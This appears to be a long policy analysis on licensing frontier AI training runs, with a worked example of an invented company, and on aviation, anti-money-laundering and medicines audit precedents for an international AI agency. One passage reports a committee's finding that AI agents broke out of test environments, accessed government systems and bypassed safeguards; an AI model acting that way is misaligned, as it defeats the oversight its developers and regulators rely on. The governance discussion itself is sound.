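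If those gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 44 times less computation than in 2019 to train an equally capable model. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP set in 2019 would have had to fall to roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP by 2025 to still cover such models. A thousand of the older chips could finish a run of that size in about 16 hours. But the experiments went only up to 10^19 FLOP, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

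Progress can also speed up suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. (It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next.) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

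That doesn't mean compute thresholds now become outdated seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, not only when it uses computation more efficiently, and a threshold still covers bigger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with more computing power. Even if this is right, some of the jump came from accumulated efficiency gains, which could make a threshold obsolete within months. An authority that needed a new act of parliament to change the threshold would be unlikely to keep up.

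It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it, but Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Belfield thinks a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030. A rising threshold keeps the authority's workload manageable, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. It might become less dangerous if society's defences improve, which Anderljung and colleagues give as a reason to revise the definition of frontier AI over time. The authority would have to judge whether those defences had improved before it stopped requiring licences for older types of model.

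Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Unlike a compute threshold, loss would reflect better data and methods. But according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), scores are hard to compare because developers divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

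A bigger problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes recent acceleration on three of four capability measures to reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Any compute threshold should therefore also count the computation used in later training.

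A capability threshold would apply the rules to a model that can, say, find and exploit serious flaws in computer networks. This is much closer to what governments worry about than the amount of computation used in training. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anderljung and colleagues want a definition that tells developers before training whether they need a licence. An authority could use the amount of training computation to decide who must give notice, then use test results to decide what restrictions to impose.

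A threshold based on the size of the developer would address a different gap, where a company does many training runs that each stay below the limit for a single run. Suppose a company carries out 20 runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. None of them reaches 10^24, but together they come to 1.8 × 10^25. A rule based on total annual computation or research spending would cover this company, and it would fit well with the company licence. It would miss a small firm that found a very efficient method or obtained a stolen model. It would also have to treat a group of subsidiaries as one developer, or companies would divide themselves up to avoid it.

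Computation is the most practical trigger for notice, capabilities are the best basis for restricting a particular model, and the developer's size is a sensible basis for rules about security and internal conduct.

### One application from notice to suspension

Suppose Kestrin, an invented company in Lorvania, already holds a company licence and wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to rent 20,000 of the older chips, and the training would take about 72 days.

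Kestrin first notifies the authority and sends it the description of the method, data and hardware. Belfield suggests adding a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plants need. In its safety case, Kestrin sets out what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the weights and when it will run tests. It bases its predictions partly on small versions of the model. An independent assessor reviews all of this.

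The authority then decides whether the run may start. Anderljung and colleagues suggest one possible standard, which would prevent large jumps in capability by capping each run at a set multiple of the largest run known to have produced a safe model. If that run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the multiple were five, Kestrin could use up to 10^26 FLOP, with an adjustment for better methods, and its plan would pass.

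The law needs to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed authority will let through training runs that nobody has examined. If it counts as refusal, the authority can block a company indefinitely without giving a reason. A fixed deadline that the authority can extend only once, and only with written reasons, would limit both problems.

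Lorvania's authority approves the run on two conditions. Kestrin must pause halfway through for tests, and it must not let the model work on other company systems until the model passes those tests. The data centre checks the licence and rents out the chips.

During the run, the authority compares the data centre's usage reports with the application. If all 20,000 chips were still working on the run after 100 days, Kestrin would have used about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 40% more than it declared. The authority should ask Kestrin to explain the excess, which may have an innocent cause, such as having to repeat a failed attempt.

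Suppose the halfway tests show that the model is far better at breaking into computer networks than Kestrin predicted. The authority orders Kestrin to suspend the run and tells the data centre to stop supplying computing power. Kestrin needn't lose the first half of the run, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. But the saved copy may already be dangerous, so the order must also stop Kestrin from using it internally or sending it to a data centre in another country.

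If Kestrin fixes the problem and finishes the run, it still needs permission to release the model. In Belfield's account, regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Anderljung and colleagues would match the decision to the risk, so Kestrin might be allowed to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. If severe risks remained, Kestrin would have to keep the model secure and consider deleting it. After a release, they suggest repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, since users may discover abilities that the tests missed.

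The authority can suspend the release licence if one of those reviews goes badly, but suspension works only while the model runs on computers that Kestrin controls. If Kestrin had published the weights, thousands of people might already have copies. Publishing weights therefore needs a separate, stricter decision.

AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A licence required only at release would not have covered most of these incidents. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that companies use models internally before release, may never release some of them, and could have any of them stolen.

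The case against licensing at the training stage is that the authority must decide before there is a finished model to test, so it may approve a dangerous run or refuse a harmless one. The halfway tests help because they let the authority approve a run on limited evidence and change its mind before the model is complete.

### What the authority needs

To handle Kestrin's application properly, a national authority would need at least the following:

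1. A statute that makes it illegal to start a large run without permission and gives the authority power to refuse. The statute should count later training and split runs towards the threshold, and let the authority revise the number without new legislation.

2. Independence from developers. The companies shouldn't choose the authority's leaders or be able to cut its budget, and officials should have to wait before taking jobs with firms they have supervised. Anderljung and colleagues suggest such waiting periods, along with rotating staff between roles, to reduce the risk that the industry captures its regulator.

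3. Technical staff who can question a safety case and tell when a company's tests are too easy. On Belfield's estimate of five to ten companies, each with one or two frontier runs a year, regulators worldwide would receive between five and 20 applications a year. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would produce many more.

4. Secure handling of secrets. The authority should collect only what it needs, delete it on a schedule and limit access to a few people. Inspectors could examine the weights on the developer's premises, so that the authority never has a copy for somebody to steal.

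5. Access before release, and during training where necessary. This includes access to the model itself, as well as the power to demand documents, visit sites and order independent audits.

6. Stop orders that take effect the same day. They must bind the data centre as well as the developer, and cover internal use and saved copies.

7. Penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. Anderljung and colleagues mention fines, public naming and the loss of a licence. They also point to an American law that lets the financial regulator bar individuals from running listed companies, which an executive may fear more than a fine the company pays.

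The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says Britain lacks several of these powers, including statutory access to models, control over internal deployment and training, and the power to issue stop orders. It adds mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Both belong on the list because a stop order is useless if the authority learns of an incident too late to act.

### Does licensing cost too much?

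Licensing can protect the companies that already dominate the industry. A safety case, a security programme and a team of lawyers cost a large company little compared with its training budget, but they could put a new competitor out of business. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licences could concentrate power among the companies that hold them. Some of them worked for likely licence holders, so it's fair to be suspicious of licensing.

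Belfield replies that almost no one can afford frontier runs already, so the rules would burden only giant companies and their partners. This is convincing for the largest runs but not for runs of 10^24 FLOP, which take about 700,000 chip-hours on the older chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, such a run would cost about $1.4 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the same price. It would make more sense to require only notification for the smaller run, and a full licence for much larger runs or for models that show dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and powers to deal with companies that abuse their dominance.

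They also worry that badly designed rules could slow AI safety research, or lock today's methods into law before anyone understands the technology well. The first problem is fairly easy to reduce, since a lot of safety research uses small models that would fall below any sensible threshold. The second is harder because, even if an authority updates its technical standards often, companies will have built their procedures around the old ones and may resist.

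Some sceptics would rather not license models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws to AI within particular industries. A medicines regulator probably does know more about a medical AI tool than a general AI authority would, but it has no reason to be monitoring a general-purpose model that escapes from a test before anyone has sold it to a hospital. Lorica considers it more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them. Under a licensing law the authority would do both, which is one reason it needs its own technical staff.

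A government could also abuse this power. It might refuse a licence to a company whose owner supports the opposition, or approve a friend's unsafe model. Anderljung and colleagues raise this risk but don't settle which checks would prevent it. Requiring the authority to give written reasons and allowing appeals would help, but a developer could use a long appeal to keep a dangerous run going. The law could let the authority stop a run immediately for perhaps 14 days and require a court's approval for anything longer.

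## How does civil aviation audit national regulators, and does it work?

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has audited the national regulators that license airlines, pilots and aircraft. ICAO says it had audited 187 states by January 2025. The audits are good at finding weak regulators. Over the past decade, states have improved their laws and staffing a fair amount, but their enforcement much less. It is harder to say whether the audits prevent accidents, because flying was also becoming safer for other reasons.

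No state has to pass an audit to join ICAO. Aviation is therefore a precedent for auditing member states' AI authorities, but not for requiring states to have one before they join.

### Members first, audits 55 years later

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, leaves licensing to states. The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it is airworthy and licenses its crew. If the treaty had no other rules on this, a Kenyan airline flying from Nairobi to Paris might need French certificates as well as Kenyan ones, and perhaps others for the countries in between.

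Article 33 removes that problem by requiring members to recognise each other's certificates and licences, as long as the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. Kenyan officials inspect the plane, and France accepts the result. France could refuse if Kenya's requirements fell below the minimum, but the convention set up no routine inspections of regulators, so France had no easy way to find out whether they did.

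Under Article 37, ICAO adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote of its Council, a smaller group of elected states. A new standard normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all members object, so no single government can veto it. An AI agency would want a similar process because compute thresholds can go out of date quickly.

A state that can't or won't follow a standard may stay in ICAO. Article 38 only requires it to notify the organisation of the difference, and ICAO then informs the other member states. In practice, only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective way of identifying and reporting their differences, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024. Many governments apparently don't know exactly where their own rules depart from the international ones. About 80% of audited states also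 have trouble publishing significant differences in the official handbook that airlines and pilots consult.

A UN member joins ICAO simply by notifying the US government, which keeps the treaty documents, and its membership takes effect 30 days later. The drafters did consider conditional admission, but not as a way to check whether a state could regulate aviation. States that were neither UN members nor neutral in the Second World War needed a four-fifths vote of ICAO's Assembly, which could attach conditions. The foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists a later amendment on expulsion and suspension, Article 93 bis, but that depends on a state's standing at the United Nations, not on how well it regulates airlines.

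ICAO started the audit programme after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s and growing traffic threatened to increase them further. By then almost every country was already a member, and nobody could realistically have made them all reapply. This is an argument for an entry condition for AI, because an agency's founders have a chance to set terms that their successors won't get. But near-universal membership also allowed ICAO to audit almost every country. A stricter organisation might have had fewer members and no right to audit the worst regulators.

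### What happens in an audit

ICAO's auditors examine the government's regulator, not airlines. They look for eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. A state must set up five of these: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, qualified technical personnel, and guidance and tools for its inspectors. The other three are ongoing duties: to license people and companies, keep checking them afterwards, and make sure they fix safety problems, by force of law if necessary.

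The auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions, each tied to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness or accident investigation. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. A state that doesn't design or build aircraft can skip the questions about that, but every state has to produce evidence for the questions that apply to it. If ICAO can't obtain enough evidence, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory".

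The result is the effective implementation score:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a state and it satisfies the auditors on 490 of the remaining 700, it scores 70%. Anyone can look up a country's score and compare it with the global average in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

Every audit question counts equally, so lacking a procedure for updating regulations lowers a state's score as much as failing to inspect its airlines. Suppose an AI agency used the same formula, with 60 questions about laws, staff and manuals and 40 about what the national authority actually does. A state with a good statute and a long manual, but an authority that approves everything, might pass 55 of the 60 and 10 of the 40. Its overall score would be 65%, close to the world average in aviation, even though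 it passed only a quarter of the questions about what its authority does.

ICAO partly deals with this by calculating two further scores. One uses only the questions on licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues. The other uses priority questions, which matter most to operational safety. An AI agency should probably publish a score like the first alongside any overall score, or set a separate minimum for it.

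After the audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan to remove the cause of each finding. ICAO changes an answer to "satisfactory" only after seeing evidence that the state has dealt with every deficiency in the finding. It can check a new law or procedure from its headquarters in Montreal, but it generally has to send a team to confirm that inspectors are carrying out inspections.

Since January 2013, ICAO has supplemented its periodic audits with continuous monitoring. States file information through an online system, and ICAO chooses which states to visit based on past results, air traffic volume and progress on old findings. It can also send a mandatory information request, and a state that ignores it or answers it badly risks a new finding.

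ICAO's audit programme has too few people to meet the demand for visits. It had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024 and relied on states to nominate experts. ICAO lists 36 full audits and six narrower ones for the three years from 2022. At 12 full audits a year, a round of all 193 members would take 16 years, so some published scores must be many years old. States also asked to postpone ten activities in those three years. ICAO can now respond to such a request with a mandatory information request and, if that fails, with its most serious kind of finding.

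ICAO issues a finding called a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a company or person keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator might certify an airline without checking whether its pilots are qualified, then let it fly abroad. ICAO sends the technical details to every member so that they can protect themselves. It says a concern means that the state isn't supervising its airlines and aircraft properly, not necessarily that any particular one is unsafe.

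### High marks for laws, low marks for enforcement

The global average rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, across the 159 states with data from the current system. The average state still fails nearly a third of the questions that apply to it. The table gives ICAO's average for each critical element, next to a rough counterpart for an AI authority.

| Critical element | Counterpart for AI | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
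|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A licensing statute | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Regulations | Detailed rules on thresholds and tests | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State system | An authority with money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified personnel | People who can question a safety case | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | Manuals and secure testing facilities | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing | Decisions on applications | 69.4 | 74.0 |
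| Surveillance | Checks on training runs and data centres | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety issues | Stop orders, penalties and follow-up | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The five elements that a state sets up improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the three that it has to carry out. Resolving safety issues was the second-weakest element in 2014, ahead only of qualified personnel. It gained two points in ten years and is now the weakest.

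This gap is much wider in some regions:

| Region, 2024 | Legislation (%) | Qualified personnel (%) | Surveillance (%) | Resolving safety issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 67.3 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| South America | 78.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 74.5 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
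| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 35.7 |

Western and Central Africa is within two points of Europe on legislation but 35 points behind on resolving safety issues, so an agency that read only the statutes would see little difference between them. Both African regions have nevertheless improved a lot. Western and Central Africa scored 34.5% on surveillance in 2014. Meanwhile, the region that includes the United States, Canada and many much smaller states fell from 64.0% to 56.6% on resolving safety issues.

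Shortages of money and staff explain a lot of this. About 45% of states don't ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, which ICAO attributes partly to better pay in the industry. An AI authority would face a worse version of this problem, since frontier developers can pay far more than airlines. About 35% of states have no effective mechanism for funding their regulators adequately. About 45% lack a complete programme for checking that airlines still meet the rules, and about 40% have no procedures for moving from fines to restrictions and suspensions when an airline doesn't fix a problem.

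Regulators can also copy the standard audit questions. In air navigation, which includes air traffic control, auditors often find technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions but leaves unclear what an inspector should verify, or how. Such guidance might earn a satisfactory answer in the audit without helping inspectors do their work. The better safeguard is for auditors to accompany the regulator's staff on an inspection and watch, because keeping the questions secret would be unfair to states that want to prepare.

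States' audit scores can also fall. Among states with at least two audits under the current system, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.3. The overall average was a rise of 4.9 points, which ICAO takes as a sign that the programme has a positive effect. That is a generous reading, since 44% of the changes were falls. Falls of this size are a good reason for an AI agency to put an expiry date on any certificate.

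### Who gives the findings force?

ICAO can't ground an airline because its regulator scored badly, and a score of 40%, for example, doesn't trigger any of the convention's enforcement measures. Under the convention, the Council reports violations to the other members and, if the state does nothing about them, to the Assembly. Harsher penalties can come only at the end of a formal dispute between states. Members must then close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and a state in default loses its vote.

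The pressure comes mostly from governments that control markets airlines want to enter. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs its own assessments of foreign authorities. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, these assessments use ICAO's eight critical elements and rate a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not the individual airlines. Because the standard is ICAO's minimum rather than American law, it is harder for a foreign government to complain that Washington is imposing its own rules.

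The FAA rates a country as Category 1 if it complies and Category 2 if it doesn't. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five deficiencies, any one of which is enough for Category 2: missing laws, a lack of expertise or resources, poorly trained staff, inadequate guidance for inspectors, and weak records and surveillance. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level under closer FAA scrutiny, but they can't add or change services with their own planes. Airlines that don't yet fly there can't start. Both groups can avoid these restrictions by hiring aircraft with crews from an airline under an acceptable regulator.

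This penalty is milder than it sounds, since existing flights can continue. Officials might hesitate to impose a total ban because it would anger passengers and invite retaliation. A freeze on growth, by contrast, costs a successful airline more every year, which gives it a reason to lobby its own government for a better regulator.

For example, the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, which prevented Mexican airlines from expanding their US routes. It restored Category 1 in September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023). On 14 August 2026, the FAA finished another assessment that put the rating at risk, according to unomasuno's *FAA terminó la evaluación aérea de México, podría perder categoría 1*. The assessors found 21 gaps, which Mexico has to close by December 2026 (The Rio Times, *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety*, 2026). Mexico keeps Category 1 in the meantime, and a final ruling is expected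 in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

Mexico gave its regulator more money and 100 new staff to avert a downgrade, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, an article on the German aviation site airliners.de. Few international reports on staffing prompt a finance ministry to do that. But Mexico's regulator regained its rating in 2023 and had 21 gaps in 2026, so it may have improved just enough to pass and then slipped back. Audits encourage this when the date is known in advance and the reward for passing is large.

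The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with American carriers. In 2013, according to a later FAA notice, it dropped countries from the list after four years without such links or significant contact between the regulators. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) placed Bangladesh and a joint authority for six Eastern Caribbean states, among others, in Category 2 as of April 2025. A country whose airlines fly only at home has no rating to lose. Similarly, trade penalties for AI would have little effect on a state that trained models for its own use and already had the chips.

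The European Union takes a blunter approach and publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. After the June 2026 update, 154 airlines were banned, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026). The EU can list a single company, as it did in June with Air Express Algeria, or every airline certified by a particular state. The same update removed all carriers certified in Kyrgyzstan from the list because the country's oversight had improved over two decades. Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*, which carries the announcement, also describes a survey in which 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to decide on safety grounds without political or economic influence.

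When the list bans all of a country's airlines, it is unfair to the careful ones, which are penalised because their government can't supervise their careless competitors. This may be hard to avoid. If outsiders can't rely on the regulator, they have to inspect each airline themselves, and recognising foreign certificates was supposed to save them that work.

### Do the audits prevent accidents?

ICAO offers one piece of evidence. It projected the number of fatal accidents in each year up to 2024 by multiplying that year's traffic by the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, then compared the projection with the actual number. Actual accidents trended downwards over the half-century, whereas the projection rises with traffic. The comparison is fairly cautious because the rate from any other year in the earlier period would have produced a higher projection.

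The comparison shows that flying became much safer, but not how much of the improvement came from audits. Holding the rate constant after 1999 assumes that nothing else would have lowered it. Aircraft, navigation and warning systems all improved over the same years, and ICAO itself credits technology, other oversight measures and growing concern about safety. The programme also began after a bad period, and such periods tend to end even without audits.

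Comparing countries would be more informative, but differences in wealth would distort the comparison. Richer states can afford more inspectors, their airlines can afford newer planes, better maintenance and better training, and their airports have better equipment. So high audit scores and low accident rates would go together even if the audits did nothing. Accidents could also affect scores, if a crash prompted a government to reform its regulator or brought in the auditors.

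A better test would follow countries before and after an American downgrade or a European ban, and compare them with similar countries that kept their access. It would have to adjust for income, fleet age, terrain and traffic volume. It would also have to separate domestic flights from flights to the United States, because the FAA scrutinizes flights to the United States more closely after a downgrade. If only those flights improved, American inspectors might be the cause.

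Fatal accidents are so rare that the effect of better oversight would be hard to detect, even in a well-designed study. A country with 100,000 flights a year and one fatal accident per million flights averages one fatal accident a decade. If accidents occur independently, the chance of a decade with none is e^(−1), or about 37%. If better oversight halves the accident rate, that chance rises to e^(−0.5), or about 61%. An accident-free decade is only about 1.6 times as likely under the better regulator, so a single country's accident-free decade is weak evidence of better oversight. Researchers would need to pool data from many countries over many years.

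The case that the audits improve safety therefore relies on common sense. Airlines that nobody checks are more likely to cut corners, and a regulator without inspectors can't check them. A high score doesn't guarantee safety, since even a very capable regulator can approve a dangerous design, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. There is better evidence that an audit combined with a threat to market access can get a government to spend money on its regulator. Mexico did so within months, while Kyrgyzstan's airlines waited much longer to benefit.

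### What would be different for AI?

Aviation auditors work from agreed standards. They can check whether a regulator verifies pilots' training because decades of flights and accidents have shown what pilots need to know. An AI auditor could confirm that Lorvania's authority requires a safety case before each large training run, but it would be much harder to judge whether the authority is right to accept the evidence in it. The British government's testers have said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Until they can, audits of AI authorities would be more reliable on staffing, independence and the use of stop orders than on whether the licensed models are safe.

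The standards would also have to change faster than aviation's. ICAO's auditors were still using the 2020 edition of their questions in 2024, and the next edition applied only from July 2025. A list of questions about AI written in 2020 would have predated ChatGPT. An AI agency could keep its questions about the regulator's powers stable and revise the technical ones every few months, although scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

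Aviation regulators also learn from failures that are difficult to hide. A crashed airliner leaves wreckage, flight recorders and bereaved families, and the rise in crashes gave governments a reason to start the audits. AI failures can be harder to detect. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, a developer may be the only one who knows that its model misbehaved inside the company, and a dangerous ability can go unnoticed in a model that millions of people use. If Lorvania reported no incidents, an auditor couldn't tell whether its developers were careful or its authority wasn't looking for incidents.

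Accident investigation, which aviation relies on to learn from its failures, is the weakest of the eight subject areas in ICAO's results, at 56.1%. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and 38% have the necessary process for investigating serious incidents, meaning near-crashes. An AI agency has even more reason to examine how national authorities investigate incidents, and to do so from its first audit. It can't count on a failure as obvious as a crash to reveal problems, and the first such failure might be far worse than the loss of one aircraft.

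Trager and colleagues noted that the great powers' interests also align more closely in aviation than in AI. China and the United States both lend experts to ICAO's audit programme, but each would probably suspect the other's AI auditors of spying.

Market pressure would also be harder to apply to AI. The FAA can freeze Mexican airlines' growth because they need American airports more than Americans need any one Mexican airline. But the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so some other government would have to penalise the states with the most to sell. If the EU banned models from a country with a failing authority, European companies might lose tools they had no good substitute for. Enforcement would be harder than for an airline, which can be turned away at the airport, because some employees would keep using the models over the internet.

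## How could different national systems be judged equivalent?

An AI agency could judge national systems by checking that they have the required laws, testing their results, grading how developed each regulator is, or letting one jurisdiction recognise another's system. International bodies and governments use these methods in other fields. For AI, the most sensible combination is probably a short list of powers that every national authority must have, plus a test of whether it uses them. States could then qualify with different laws.

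Equivalence is a finding that a national system achieves the same result as the standard in a different form. Suppose the agency's standard requires a licence before each large training run. A country without licences might instead require developers to send their plans to a safety board 60 days before a run, and let them start on day 61 unless the board forbids it. If the board reads every plan in time, it can stop a dangerous run as reliably as a licensing authority can, so the country shouldn't be rejected for lacking licences. Another country might let developers train models without review and make them pay for any damage. Its officials couldn't stop a run, so its system shouldn't count as equivalent, however large the damages.

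### Checking for laws and institutions

The simplest audit is to check whether the required laws and bodies exist. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues take as one of their models, starts this way. Its assessors rate each country's "technical compliance" with 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. Countries may use different legal means to meet a recommendation. But under the *Methodology* for the current round (FATF 2022), each country must prove that it complies, and only laws in force by the end of the assessors' visit count. Assessors also weigh the criteria instead of just counting them, so one serious gap can justify the lowest rating on a recommendation even if the country meets other criteria.

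An AI agency could likewise audit whether a country's laws give its national authority what it needs, such as independence from developers and the power to issue stop orders that bind data centres. Most of the evidence would be public, so companies would not have to reveal secrets, and lawyers from different countries would usually agree on the result. But a government can pass such an audit by enacting the required laws in a single session of parliament, then leave the authority without staff.

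### Testing for results

FATF therefore gives each country a second set of ratings, for effectiveness. These measure how far the country achieves 11 "immediate outcomes". One outcome is that supervisors check banks in proportion to the risks, and that banks take precautions and report suspicious transactions. Another is that the authorities investigate money laundering and punish the offenders. Experts from other governments rate the country's effectiveness on each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. Under FATF's rules, if a government doesn't produce evidence that its system is effective, the assessors must conclude that it isn't.

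The two sets of ratings are far apart. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) averaged the results for the 120 jurisdictions with published assessments at the end of 2021. The top two grades count as satisfactory.

| Jurisdictions | Satisfactory technical compliance (%) | Satisfactory effectiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85 | 43 |
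| Members of its regional partner bodies only | 73 | 14 |
| All 120 | 76 | 21 |

Supervision is the closest parallel to an AI authority's work, and only 10% of countries did it effectively. While 52% had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, only 9% were substantially effective in that area. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results.

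These figures exaggerate the lag somewhat, because a follow-up report can raise a country's technical rating when it improves a law, but the effectiveness ratings all date from the original assessment. The recommendation on assessing risk allows a fairer comparison. Among countries that belong only to the regional bodies, about 70% had satisfactory technical ratings for it after follow-up, but only 42% did at the time of the original assessment, when 19% were effective at understanding and acting on their risks. Timing therefore accounts for more than half of the gap on this topic, though the remaining 23 points are still a large lag.

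Governments also prepare for assessors' visits. FATF found that nearly two-thirds of 59 sampled countries had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, which often left too little time to act on it. An AI authority could likewise publish an impressive enforcement policy a month before its audit.

For AI, one outcome could be that the authority knows about every large training run in its country. Auditors could test this by comparing its records with chip sales and electricity use. Another could be that developers report incidents promptly and the authority acts on them. Auditors could check this by reading the authority's files and interviewing developers' staff. It would be much harder to judge whether developers had protected their models' weights from theft. The agency should rate that outcome by having testers try to break in, with permission, and seeing how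 far they get.

### Grading maturity

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades medicines regulators on four levels, which gives a weak regulator more guidance on what to do next than a failing grade would. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist. A level 2 system performs part of its essential work, a level 3 system is "stable, well-functioning and integrated", and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving.

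WHO's (2023) manual for these assessments divides regulation into functions, such as inspecting factories, overseeing clinical trials and authorising products. Each function has its own list of questions, each assigned to one of the four levels. To reach level 3, a function needs full marks on every question from levels 1 and 2 and on 90% of those from level 3, with a plan to fix the rest within a year. The regulator's overall level is that of its weakest function.

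This is much harsher than an average. In one of WHO's examples, a function has 60 questions, 11 of them from the two lowest levels. A regulator that had done nothing about one of those 11 would stay at level 1, even with full marks on the other 59. An AI authority with excellent testers but no power to stop a training run would also stay at level 1, which seems right.

WHO also gives only 0.75 of a mark for a practice that is complete but recent. The regulator gets the full mark only once it can show that it has kept the practice up. This would reduce the benefit of adopting practices just before the audit.

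By December 2025, 19 countries had reached level 3 or 4 in the benchmarking, according to WHO's *2025 annual report* (2026). The total rises to 62, a little under a third of WHO's 194 member states, if it includes countries whose regulators WHO had assessed as listed or transitional authorities, a status meant to help other countries rely on their work. More than 19 countries' regulators would probably reach level 3 or 4 if assessed, because countries usually have to ask for a formal assessment and some with good regulators may not have asked. Still, WHO launched the current tool in 2016, so the upper levels are clearly hard to reach.

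A regulator normally has to reach level 3 before WHO evaluates its performance and lists it, according to the international development news site Devex. But regulators can get provisional status first. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, reports that in July 2026 WHO named 12 medical-device regulators as eligible for transitional status, with evaluations for full status to follow. An AI agency would be under similar pressure to trust the leading AI states first and examine them later. If it does this, it should at least set a date when the provisional status expires.

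Grading national authorities by level would suit AI because states need different amounts of regulation. The agency could let a level 2 authority supervise data centres that only run finished models, and require level 3 before a country hosts frontier training runs. Most countries would then not need to build a level 3 authority.

### Recognition by another jurisdiction

In the European Union, companies may send personal data to a foreign country without extra safeguards if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. The Commission examines the country's laws, its courts and the independence of its regulator. European data-protection authorities then give an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote before the Commission adopts its decision.

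The EU's Court of Justice set the test in October 2015, in a case that began with a complaint from the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Another country's protection of personal data must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country may use different means, but they have to work in practice. The court struck down Safe Harbour, a 2000 arrangement under which American companies promised to follow certain privacy principles. The promises didn't bind the American government, whose national security demands took priority over them, and the European Commission had not found that US law kept those demands within limits.

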